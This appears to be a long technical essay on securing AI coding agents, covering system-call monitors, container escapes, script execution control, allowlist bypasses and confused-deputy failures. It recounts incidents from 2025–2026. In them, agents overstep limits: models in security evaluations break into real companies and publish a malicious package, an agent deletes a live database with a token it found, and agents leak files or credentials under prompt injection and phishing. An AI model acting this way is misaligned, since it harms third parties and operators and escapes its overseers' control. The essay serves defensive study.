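The most relevant fault is that both tools missed calls. They load as a library while a program is starting, and by then even ls, the command that lists files, had made more than 100 system calls. They could also miss a program entirely, because a new program loads the monitor only if it inherits the right settings from the program that started it. The researchers found this by accident when one of their own test programs started another with no settings. An agent may start hundreds of programs in a session,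 so this kind of monitor could miss some of the agent's work even when nobody is trying to evade it.

The other faults were in the rewriting itself. zpoline could overwrite ordinary data that looked like a system-call instruction. lazypoline changed instructions while other threads might be running them, and removed a safeguard that normally stops a program when it jumps to an empty address.

The researchers built a replacement called K23. In trial runs, it records which instructions make system calls. There are few of them, from 7 in a very simple command to 92 in the database program redis. When the program runs for real, K23 uses a slow but complete kernel tracing feature during start-up, then switches to rewriting the recorded instructions. A second kernel feature catches any calls the rewriting misses. In tests with servers and databases, programs under K23 ran at about 98% of their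 normal speed, compared with 57% when the second kernel feature handled every call.

K23 seems to improve coverage, but it is less clear that it qualifies as a reference monitor. A reference monitor has to be tamperproof, and K23 shares memory with the program it watches and depends on another mechanism to protect its internal data. Seccomp filters have none of these faults because they run in the kernel.

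### Four classes of container escape

A container is a group of processes that a program called a container runtime sets up and isolates from the rest of the machine using namespaces. The container shares the host's kernel. Official container advisories describe failures that fall roughly into four classes.

Some flaws are in the shared kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), the security bulletins for Google's managed container service, reported a pair of Linux flaws called DirtyFrag on 11 May 2026. They allowed an ordinary user inside a container to become administrator of the host. One depended on a system call that Google's default seccomp profile blocks, so it did not affect containers that used the profile. A full fix required a patched kernel, and Google listed patched versions of its container operating system on 24 June. In the meantime, Google advised against relying on containers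 as a security boundary, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common".

Other flaws are in the runtime. On 5 November 2025, Sarai announced three in runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025). Each could lead to a complete escape if someone ran a malicious container image. While preparing a container, runc has to cover up or write to special files that control the kernel. A malicious image could change what one of those file names referred to, so that runc used its high privileges on the wrong file. Garfinkel had described the same type of mistake in a sandbox 22 years earlier.

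One of the three was a variant of a flaw from 2019. The original fix made runc check what kind of file it was writing to, but not whether it was the correct one. The maintainers had said publicly that this was insufficient, but the new report arrived before they had finished a better fix. The November releases contained more than 20 patches, and the maintainers also reviewed every place where runc writes to a file. According to Sarai, neither AppArmor nor the similar system SELinux could stop the worst form of the attack, because the runtime has enough privilege to do the damage.

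An operator can also give a container more privilege than it needs. Google's bulletin of 1 May 2026 covers another kernel flaw, which did not affect clusters in the more restricted "Autopilot" mode under their default settings. Those clusters might become vulnerable if an operator switched off the seccomp profile or let containers administer the network. Google fixed the flaw with a kernel update. Advisories tend to mention excess privilege as a condition for exploiting another flaw. If an operator gives a container control of the host, there is no software flaw to patch, and the operator has to change the settings.

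The last class involves the services that create and manage containers, which take requests over a network and often have authority over many machines. On 2 September 2026, Google reported that one such service had failed to check permissions when someone registered a group of machines. An outsider who knew certain details of another customer's project could register machines there and then act under some of that project's identities. Google added the missing check on its own servers and found that nobody had exploited the flaw. This was not strictly a container escape, because the attacker did not need to be in a container.

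Flaws in the kernel and the runtime break the boundary by letting a program reach something the policy forbids. In the management case, every container could work as designed. The service carries out a valid request with its own authority, much as the gym's booking system did when it removed a stranger from a waitlist.

Still, the Google case isn't quite like the API key on GitHub. Google never wanted outsiders to register machines in other people's projects, so one fixed check could block every attempt without inconveniencing anyone. No equivalent check exists for publishing a project.

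### What a stronger boundary changes

Good evidence supports stronger boundaries. Google's bulletins describe three kernel flaws published within two weeks of each other: the flaw of 1 May, DirtyFrag and Fragnesia. None affected containers in GKE Sandbox, which uses gVisor. This matters because kernel fixes take time. Fragnesia became public on 14 May, but Google's fixes for its machines running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, arrived on 16 July. Anyone running agents in ordinary containers on those machines had only partial protection for two months.

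gVisor did not help with a group of flaws that Google reported on 18 June 2026 in containerd, another program that manages containers. The most serious could let an attacker with permission to create containers take over the host. containerd reads parts of a container's description on the host before it starts gVisor, so the damage could happen before the stronger boundary existed. Google had patched its own container operating system within two days. An agent that only runs commands inside a container it did not create would not have that permission, but an agent that manages a company's servers might well need it.

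Virtual machines need fixes too. A separate bulletin from Google Cloud (2026), dated 7 August, describes a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Google fixed it on running machines, and customers of its managed service did not have to act. A company that runs its own virtual machines would have to arrange such fixes itself.

Even if a boundary has no flaws, the operator still has to decide what access to grant. That decision was much easier with Janus than it is with AI agents. A document viewer doesn't need the internet, so Janus could block its network access completely, and an attacker who took control of the viewer had nowhere to send the user's files. An operator can't block network access for an agent whose task is to publish code.

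## Why do rules about programs fail on interpreters and shell built-ins?

An operator who can't shut off the network might instead restrict which programs an agent runs, for example by allowing only Git and the project's test runner. Such rules are easy to write, and they seem closer to how a user would describe an action than rules about system calls do, because most programs have a recognisable purpose. The kernel can enforce them when a program starts, or the harness can compare each command with an allowlist of commands that may run without the user's approval. But some programs carry out instructions that neither the kernel nor the harness has checked, and some commands don't start a program at all.

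### What reaches the kernel when code runs

On Linux, a process starts a program with the execve system call. The kernel receives the program's file, its arguments (the words that follow the command's name) and its environment variables (named settings that one program passes to the next). Security modules can then check the file and block it from running.

*TOMOYO Linux* (2026) describes a security module that keeps a list, for each process, of the programs that led to it. A new process inherits its parent's list, and the kernel adds a name whenever the process calls execve. If someone logs in and runs the `date` command from the Bash shell, the list for that command includes Bash and the programs that ran before it. A policy can therefore use more than a single program name, but the list doesn't record what a program does between execve calls.

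Machine code can also enter a process after it has started, usually from a shared library. *PS-UIE* (2026), a system that checks the integrity of code inside virtual machines, therefore steps in when a program starts, when a file is loaded into memory as executable code, and when existing memory is made executable. In each case, the processor is about to gain permission to run code directly.

A script can run without that permission. An interpreter is a program, such as Python or a shell, that reads instructions as data and carries them out itself, so the processor runs only the interpreter's machine code. If a user runs a script by name, the kernel checks the script's file as it would a program's, then starts the interpreter specified in the first line. But if the user starts Python and gives it the script's name, the kernel checks Python and then receives only a request to read the script.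 The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, which covers a security module that allows only code from verified sources to run, describes such scripts as "merely text files that are read".

Python can also run code without a script file. It accepts code as an argument, from the keyboard, or through a pipe (a channel that carries one program's output to another). Code in an argument reaches the kernel as text, but the kernel cannot work out what Python will do with it.

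Unix has long had a separate permission for executing a file. Corbet (2020) observes in *From O_MAYEXEC to trusted_for()* that this permission controls execution only "some of the time", because anyone can run a script that lacks it by passing the script to its interpreter. Rules that identify the calling program have a similar weakness. If OpenShell's policy lets Python connect to a site, any script that Python runs can connect to it too.

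### Linux's executability check

Mickaël Salaün, the developer of Landlock, spent several years trying to extend the kernel's rules to scripts. His earlier proposals included a new option for opening files and a new system call. In 2025, Linux 6.14 adopted a version that consists of a flag named AT_EXECVE_CHECK and two settings called securebits.

Before running a script, an interpreter opens it and passes the open file to the kernel with the flag set, using a variant of the execve call. The kernel reports whether it would allow the file to execute, without starting anything. Passing the open file instead of its name prevents the kind of race between check and use that affected Janus. The contents could still change if another process can write to the file, so the check works best on systems where no file is both writable and executable.

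The flag has no policy of its own. When kernel developer Theodore Ts'o asked what security policy it was supposed to enforce, Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* answered that it covers whatever checks the system already applies to programs. These include file permissions, access lists, security modules, and settings that forbid execution from a whole disk or folder.

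The securebits tell an interpreter what to do with the kernel's answer. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) defines them as follows:

- SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE asks the interpreter to run a script file only if the kernel's check succeeds.
- SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE asks it to refuse code that a user types or passes as an argument. If code arrives through an open file or a pipe, the interpreter should run it only if the kernel approves that source.

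When neither bit is set, which is the default, an interpreter should still make the check but ignore the result, so that an administrator can log what a stricter policy would have refused. Setting only the first bit suits a user's session, where the aim is to prevent people from running an untrusted script by accident. Setting only the second suits a service with no human user, if something else already verifies its scripts. Setting both suits a system service that should run only trusted scripts.

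A harness could set these bits before it starts an agent's command. According to Salaün, in *[PATCH v20 2/6] security*, a process needs no special privileges to set them, and the programs it starts inherit them. Two more settings lock the bits in place. The table shows what should happen when both bits are on.

| How the code runs | What the kernel receives | Result if the interpreter obeys both bits |
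|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | A program start, with the program's file | The kernel checks the file as usual |
| Script run by its own name | A program start, with the script's file | The kernel checks the script as usual |
| Script passed to an interpreter | The interpreter's start, then a file read | The script runs only if the kernel would let it execute |
| Code in an argument | The interpreter's start, with the code as text | The interpreter refuses the code |
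| Code through a pipe | The interpreter's start, then a read from the pipe | The interpreter refuses the code, because the kernel can approve only regular files |

This all depends on the interpreter's cooperation. Python reads a script with the same kind of system call it uses to read a spreadsheet, so the kernel can't distinguish the file that contains instructions from the one that doesn't. The securebits have no effect on Python unless its developers have added the check. Many other programs, including some text editors and build tools, can also run instructions from a file, and each would need the same change. *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec* acknowledges this limit, saying that the feature makes sense for trusted programs "willing to enforce a security policy" and that untrusted ones belong in a sandbox.

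According to the documentation, whether an interpreter should make the check depends on how much the code it runs can access. A Python script on a server can make any system call and open any file that its user can, so Python should support the securebits. The JavaScript engine in a web browser also runs strangers' code, but the browser should already have put it in a sandbox where it can't harm the user's files, so the engine doesn't need the check. By that standard, Python in a tightly restricted sandbox is more like the browser's JavaScript than like Python on an ordinary server.

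### Adoption by 2026

Most of the completed work is in the kernel. In December 2025, Wu (2025), in *[GIT PULL] IPE update for 6.19*, submitted support for the flag in IPE, which until then could check the Python interpreter but not the scripts it ran. *[PATCH OLK-6.6 0/6] Script execution control* adds the check to an older kernel that openEuler uses.

Salaün (2025) still listed changes to interpreters among the next steps in August 2025. A post on the Python developers' forum, *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, proposes adding the check to the standard version of Python. Musl, a small library that many Linux programs are built on, still lacked the function and the flag on 30 June 2026, when Soss (2026), in *[PATCH v2] add execveat syscall wrapper*, proposed adding them. Programs can make the call without musl, so this isn't a serious obstacle, but it suggests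 that few have tried. For now, an operator who sets the securebits can't assume that a given version of Python or Bash enforces them.

Full adoption of the check would still leave a problem for coding agents, because the check is designed for systems where one group supplies trusted code and everyone else runs it. A coding agent writes a test and runs it a few seconds later, which a rule against files that are both writable and executable would prevent. Relaxing the rule for the project folder would make the agent's own scripts trusted. The IPE documentation recommends the module for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, and calls it "a long-way off" for general-purpose computing.

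Neither securebit suits an agent well. According to the kernel documentation, SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE on its own is meant for trusted users whom nobody has fooled, but an agent that reads web pages may be fooled by them. This bit also leaves the agent free to type commands. SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE would block those commands, but a harness commonly runs a command by starting a shell and passing it the command as text, and a shell that obeyed the bit would refuse every such request. An agent that only runs scripts from an approved collection could work with both bits set, but it could do much less.

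Script execution control also has a different aim, which *Closing the script execution control gap* (Salaün, 2024) describes as keeping attackers from running their own code after they have a foothold on a machine. According to the kernel documentation, someone might use environment variables to make the wrong program run, "which is OK" as long as the program is vetted. That is reasonable if the worry is foreign code, but it doesn't address cases like this one, where Git, a vetted program, uploaded the API key.

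### Commands that start no program

A shell built-in is a command that the shell carries out itself, without starting a separate program. For example, the commands that change the current folder and set environment variables have to be built in, because every process has its own current folder and environment. A separate program could change only its own copy, which would disappear when the program finished.

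A built-in therefore never appears in a record of program starts. Changing the folder still requires a system call, but setting a variable may only change the shell's own memory. The kernel receives the new value later, when the shell starts another program and passes its environment along.

A harness may approve a program by name, but environment variables can determine which folders the shell searches for that program, where the program finds its libraries and which settings it uses. A command can therefore behave differently than it did when someone put it on the allowlist. *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the CVE Program's public record of CVE-2026-22708, describes such a flaw in the code editor Cursor. Before version 2.3 fixed it, Cursor let its agent run certain shell built-ins without the user's approval even though they were not on the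 allowlist, so a prompt injection could alter variables that influence trusted commands.

The harness needs to check built-ins too, but checking each command separately is not enough. To judge a command, it also needs to track the state that earlier commands left behind. File and network rules don't have this problem, because a built-in that writes to a file has to make system calls like any other code.

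### One name, many effects

Even if every command started a program, you couldn't reliably tell from the program's name what the command would do. Git can display a project's history or upload the project to another computer, depending on its arguments. Some programs exist only to run another program, for example with a time limit, so an allowlist that includes one of them allows nearly any program to run.

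Configuration matters just as much. What a test runner does depends on the project's test files and settings, which a coding agent can usually edit. A user who approves "run the tests" on Monday has also approved whatever those files contain on Friday, because the command is the same.

A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how easily a person can misjudge a command. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran one network diagnostic without asking. That command contacts other computers, and some of the data it sends comes from its arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that a prompt injection in a code file could make the agent read secrets and leak them through this command. The exemption probably looked safe because people use the command to test connections, not to transfer files.

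*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the design violated least privilege and secure information flow. It violated least privilege because an agent doesn't need every shell command, with unrestricted arguments, at every moment of a task. It violated secure information flow because the contents of a secret file reached an unknown destination. The paper doesn't count the case as a failure of complete mediation, presumably because the harness did check the command against its list, which wrongly allowed it. Taking the diagnostic off the list fixes that mistake, but somebody still has to decide whether each remaining command is safe to allow. A network rule that covered the diagnostic's traffic would have stopped the leak regardless of the command's name.

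### Better command checks, or none

A more thorough check would classify the whole invocation, meaning the program and its arguments, variables, and input and output files. This is difficult because shell language is complicated. If the harness parses a command differently from the shell, the shell runs something other than what the harness approved. Janus had a similar problem when it interpreted file names differently from the kernel.

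*ParseGap* (2026), a study of this mismatch in coding agents, proposes a repair named ShellPlan, which translates the command text once into a structured plan and compares the plan with a policy and with a description of the permitted uses of each program. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs directly, without giving the text to a shell. It also checks the programs that several wrapper commands would run, such as the command that sets a time limit. The principle is the same as in Ostia, where the component that checked a file name also opened the file.

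This approach requires ShellPlan to do the shell's job. It fills in variables, matches file-name patterns and connects programs to files. It carries out some built-ins itself and even reproduces the way Bash reports how long a command took. It stops instead of guessing in certain ambiguous cases, such as when a variable's value contains file-name pattern characters, so some legitimate commands will fail. Someone also has to write and maintain a description of every permitted program. ShellPlan can ensure that the right command runs, which is a real improvement. But when that command runs a Python script, the plan contains the script's name and not what the script does, and ShellPlan can no more inspect what happens inside the interpreter than the kernel can.

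A harness can instead ask the user whenever it can't parse a command. This is easy to build, and the command doesn't run if nobody answers. But an agent working overnight then has to wait until morning, and the commands a harness can't parse are often ones a person can't read either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a user may approve a harmful action because the prompt is unclear, and users who get many prompts may stop reading them.

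The remaining option is to drop command lists and let the agent run any command inside a sandbox. This removes the need to parse shell language or predict what a script will do, and it treats built-ins, scripts and compiled programs alike. However, it takes more work to set up, and a task fails if it needs something the operator left out. Even a crude list lets a harness pause before a command that deletes files, whereas a sandbox that lets the agent edit a project will usually let it delete the project too.

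Isolation is better for security, because a command list fails once the agent, or whoever is steering it, finds a permitted command with a forbidden effect. A list still helps prevent accidents, because an agent about to delete the wrong folder will probably use the ordinary delete command, which is the one command a list is sure to cover.

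## How can harm pass through permitted services, files and credentials?

Even a well-isolated agent needs some access, usually to a few services, a folder it can change and a credential or two, such as a password or an API key. Each of these can allow more than the task requires. In several incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents did harm through a service, file or credential that was working as designed.

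### A compiler overwrites the billing records

Much of this fits an old pattern called the confused deputy, in which a person who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it to do it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler that could write debugging information to a file the customer named. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own folder, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost the records.

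Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's folder, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to its own folder, but some people might have a right to put files there. It could refuse to touch the billing file, but the folder contained other sensitive files and would probably contain more later. The code had been correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

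The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who had given it access to the folder. It had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority didn't involve access to files.

Hardy concluded that operating systems should use capabilities, each of which both identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the staff would give it another for the statistics. The compiler would no longer use its own permissions to open a file that a customer named, so a customer would gain nothing by naming the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused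 deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

AI agents are easily confused deputies. The compiler took one file name from the customer, and everyone knew where it came from. An agent takes in text from its user, web pages and files, and any of it may influence what the agent does next. The harness carries out every tool call with the same authority, because a call contains an action and its arguments but no record of which text led to it.

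### An approved service accepts uploads to any account

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and works in a folder the user selects. An egress proxy limits the machine's outbound connections to a list of approved domains. The list has to include Anthropic's API domain, because Cowork can't function without it.

That API also stores files for anyone who has a key. An outside researcher reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to someone else's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the list.

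Claude was allowed to read the user's files, and the attacker was allowed to store data in their own account. The upload was harmful only because it combined these two permissions, and the proxy had no rule about combining them.

Anthropic, which previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now describes an entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function reachable through it. This is a looser sense of "capability" than Hardy's, in which each capability covers one object. An allowlist entry covers everything at a domain, including functions its owner adds later.

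A rule about the method and path of each request, like those in OpenShell, could have blocked all uploads. But it might not have distinguished an upload to the user's account from one to a stranger's, because the two can have the same method and path and differ only in the key.

Anthropic's fix therefore checks which key each request uses. Each session gets its own token, a temporary credential with limited permissions. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry that token, so an upload with any other key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the sender's behalf, which would have been another indirect route.

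The new check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers would receive a valid request from a valid customer in either case, and they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from others. But controls inside a virtual machine are more exposed to the agent. By Anthropic's count, only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained administrator rights inside the machine.

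The repair is also easier for Anthropic than for most operators, because Anthropic issues the tokens and runs the service that accepts them. For every other approved service, somebody would have to find out how it identifies accounts and write a similar check. That check would verify whose account receives the data, but not whether the user wanted to send it. It would not have kept the API key in the earlier example off GitHub if the agent published the project under the developer's own account.

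Anthropic takes this incident as evidence that custom software is weaker than well-tested components such as gVisor, and it names its allowlist proxy as the part that failed. That diagnosis seems slightly off, because the proxy applied its rule correctly, and a more widely used proxy with the same list would have let the same files through.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which complete mediation failed. The package service was also a confused deputy there, because the agents used its internet access.

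### Settings that run programs

An agent that can write only in its project folder can still cause harm outside it, because many of the files there control what other software runs. A settings file may specify the program that runs the tests or the interpreter that an editor starts. It may also define a hook, a command that a tool runs automatically at a certain moment, such as when someone opens the project. The tool that reads such a file runs whatever it specifies, with the tool's own permissions.

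Developers often download a stranger's project just to review a proposed change. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings first, during startup, so a hook in those settings could run before the user agreed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run this early.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it interprets or runs the project's configuration. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, since a file can be untrustworthy even if it is already on the user's disk.

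A trust prompt offers limited protection, however, because the user accepts a whole folder at once, usually without reading every file, and the agent may change the files afterwards.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a Pillar Security series (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), reported ways to cross the sandbox boundary in four coding agents. Most worked because trusted software outside the sandbox later used something the agent could write. The vendors rated the flaws differently. OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty for one, while Google downgraded two as difficult to exploit.

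One defence is to make settings files read-only for the agent, or to ask the user before the agent changes one. This can be inconvenient because the agent's job often includes editing the test configuration. Cohen and colleagues also recommend running the helper programs that read these files under the same restrictions as the agent, where possible. A hook the agent wrote would then have no more access than the agent. This seems better because nobody has to list every file that might contain instructions. But an editor has many such helpers, and some need access the agent shouldn't have.

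### Test targets that turned out to be real

AI companies use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well their models can break into computers. In these exercises, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice system. In 2026, several of these exercises reached real organisations.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems. All three took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the prompts listed the systems that were part of the exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

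In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice system, found the real company instead and attacked it. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini did much the same in May. During another of Irregular's exercises, it broke into three companies' systems. Here too, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details from public code repositories in the other two. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google says Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test, stopped when it identified them as real, and did no damage.

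At the network level, a connection to a practice system is the same kind of event as a connection to a real company. The name could not distinguish them, because the practice system and the company had the same name. The login checks at the other end could not distinguish them either, since a correct password proves only that the caller has it.

Still, a low-level rule could easily have expressed this information. The evaluators knew, or could have listed, which addresses belonged to the practice network, and a firewall could have blocked all others. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A source told Sabin that the AI labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side may have expected something different.

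The internet was open, so the models had to notice for themselves that a target was real. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' stated belief that everything was simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. The agent treated what the sandbox let it reach as evidence of what it was allowed to do, so a mistake in the sandbox's boundary led it to misunderstand the task. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

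Claude Mythos 5 responded less well. In its exercise, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In replays, clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but in most replays it continued. All these models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

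Anthropic suggested in July that a prompt clearly listing the permitted systems would probably have prevented the problem, but a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some reason for doubt. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. Agents still went beyond the scope in 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. AISI's *Incident Report*, which appears to cover the same test, describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. Listing permitted systems in the prompt may make an agent more careful, but the list has to be enforced in the network to stop the agent from reaching other systems.

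### A valid token deletes a live database

In late April 2026, an agent destroyed data without any attacker or hacking exercise. Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, gave a routine job to the coding agent Cursor, which was running on Claude. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Instead of asking Crane, it looked for a workaround and found an API token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that contained the live database at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

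The deletion took about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that it disrupted the business for 30 hours.

Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out as it would have for any automated script. The token worked for everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

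The case resembles Hardy's, although nobody was trying to trick the agent. The agent was working in staging, but its token gave it authority over the whole account. If the token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused the request. Limiting the token this way is ordinary least privilege, and it would have worked without any knowledge of what the agent was trying to do.

Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that deleting the volume had only made its backups look unavailable, although SecureWorld reported that they were deleted too. Railway now delays deleting backups as well.

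Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, also gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API. Those deletions previously took effect at once, although customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it.

This repair delays the deletion by two days, which gives somebody time to notice a mistake without the system having to know whether the user wanted the data deleted. It works less well if the agent is running a long job and nobody checks the result until the following week. It also has no equivalent for leaks, because an operator can't recall files once a stranger has copied them.

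### A user passes on someone else's instruction

An agent can also send out credentials because its user told it to. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this in a controlled exercise by emailing an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine, but one set-up step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.

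That result comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often Claude would obey such requests. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the contrast fits Anthropic's explanation that the defences in the model rely on what the user wants. They can catch a web page's request for something the user didn't want, but here the instruction came from the user, so there was nothing unusual to detect.

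The confusion began one step earlier, with the employee, who had the authority to instruct Claude. The researcher posed as a colleague who needed help and used that authority through the employee. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done what Claude did.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, either through egress controls that block the outside address or through file rules that keep the credentials out of reach. By default, Claude Code's sandbox denies network access unless the user allows it, but it lets programs read files. Asking the user to approve the connection would be weak protection, because the user has just asked for the task. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

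Keeping credentials away from the agent, as OpenShell does with its model key, is the more dependable of these defences. An egress rule works only if the destination isn't approved, and in the Cowork case the destination was approved. Cowork also keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine, but it can't keep the user's documents out, because the agent needs to work on them.

### Where the missing information was

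In each case, a particular piece of information distinguished the harmful action from the permitted one. That information usually existed somewhere, but the component that made the decision either didn't have it or had no rule that used it.

| Case | Information that separated permitted from harmful | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | Whether the write relied on the customer's authority or the staff's | In the compiler, which had no way to pass it to the operating system |
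| Cowork upload | Whether the key belonged to the user's session | In the virtual machine, which had the session's token |
| OpenAI's package service | Whether a request was for a package or for something else an agent wanted | In the service, where requests from agents arrived |
| Settings in a downloaded project | Whether the user trusted the folder | With the user, whom the harness had not yet asked |
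| Settings that an agent changes | Whether the user or the agent wrote them | In the harness or kernel at the time of writing, but not in the program that read them later |
| Evaluation targets | Which systems belonged to the exercise | With the evaluators, who had put it in neither the prompt nor the network rules |
| PocketOS deletion | That the job concerned staging and the volume was live | Partly in the user's request and partly, it seems, in Railway's records |
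| Phishing exercise | That a stranger had written the prompt and what they wanted | In the email and with its sender, outside every layer of the agent |

The most precise fixes moved the information to a component that could act on it. Anthropic gave Cowork's proxy the session token and made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading a project's settings. The same approach would have worked for the evaluations if someone had turned the list of practice systems into a firewall rule.

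It doesn't work for the phishing exercise, because no component had the necessary information. The harness could record that the prompt came from the user's keyboard, which was true but irrelevant. An operator can only limit what the agent can read and where it can send data.

In the PocketOS case, the information needed to block the deletion was split between the user, who had set a task in staging, and Railway, which hosted the live volume. A rule against the deletion would have had to combine the two, barring an agent with a job in staging from changing anything outside it. Railway's API could enforce part of that rule through a narrower token, but somebody had to choose the token before the agent started work, and again before the next task.

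## What must a policy language be able to say about an agent?

A policy language is the formal notation for the rules that a reference monitor applies, and it determines whether an operator can write a rule like the one PocketOS needed. Every policy language lets its rules refer only to certain things, such as users, tools, arguments or earlier actions. The rules people already give their agents are a good starting point for judging whether those limits matter.

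### The rules people give coding agents

Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The harness passes this file to the model, which usually follows it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 of these files from 64 popular GitHub projects, as they stood on 23 May 2026. The sample favoured recent AI-agent projects and excluded projects that were inactive or had fake popularity ratings.

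A language model split the files into 2,116 statements, each containing one claim or constraint, and labelled them. A script then checked that the statements covered the files completely and matched the original wording. Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results separately, and human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 statements (about 5%) and found the labels correct. Most of the labels therefore depend on the judgement of models.

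Of the statements, 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The rest described the project. The researchers then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a monitor would need to enforce them.

| What a monitor would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the system would help, because the policy is about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
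| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| A single command, file access or network connection | 29% | Never upload directly to the main branch |
| A memory of earlier events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The policies in the last three rows, 83% of the total, concern something observable on the system. But the largest of these groups is about what files contain, and Zheng and colleagues leave those policies to linters (programs that check code style and quality). Only 45% of the policies concern events that a kernel monitor could act on.

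Only a minority of policies need a memory of earlier actions, but 81% of the projects had at least one. Some require two steps to happen in a set order. Others require the agent to keep two files consistent, work through a release checklist, or follow one kind of change with another.

Most policies also leave out information a monitor would need. Only 26.4% of the observable ones were complete as written. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Among policies that needed a memory, 95% were incomplete in one of these ways. A sandbox vendor that wrote one set of rules for all its users could therefore cover only about a quarter of the observable policies.

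The study covers only rules that the maintainers of public projects wrote down, and most of these projects build AI software. Many of the rules are more about good engineering than security.

### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

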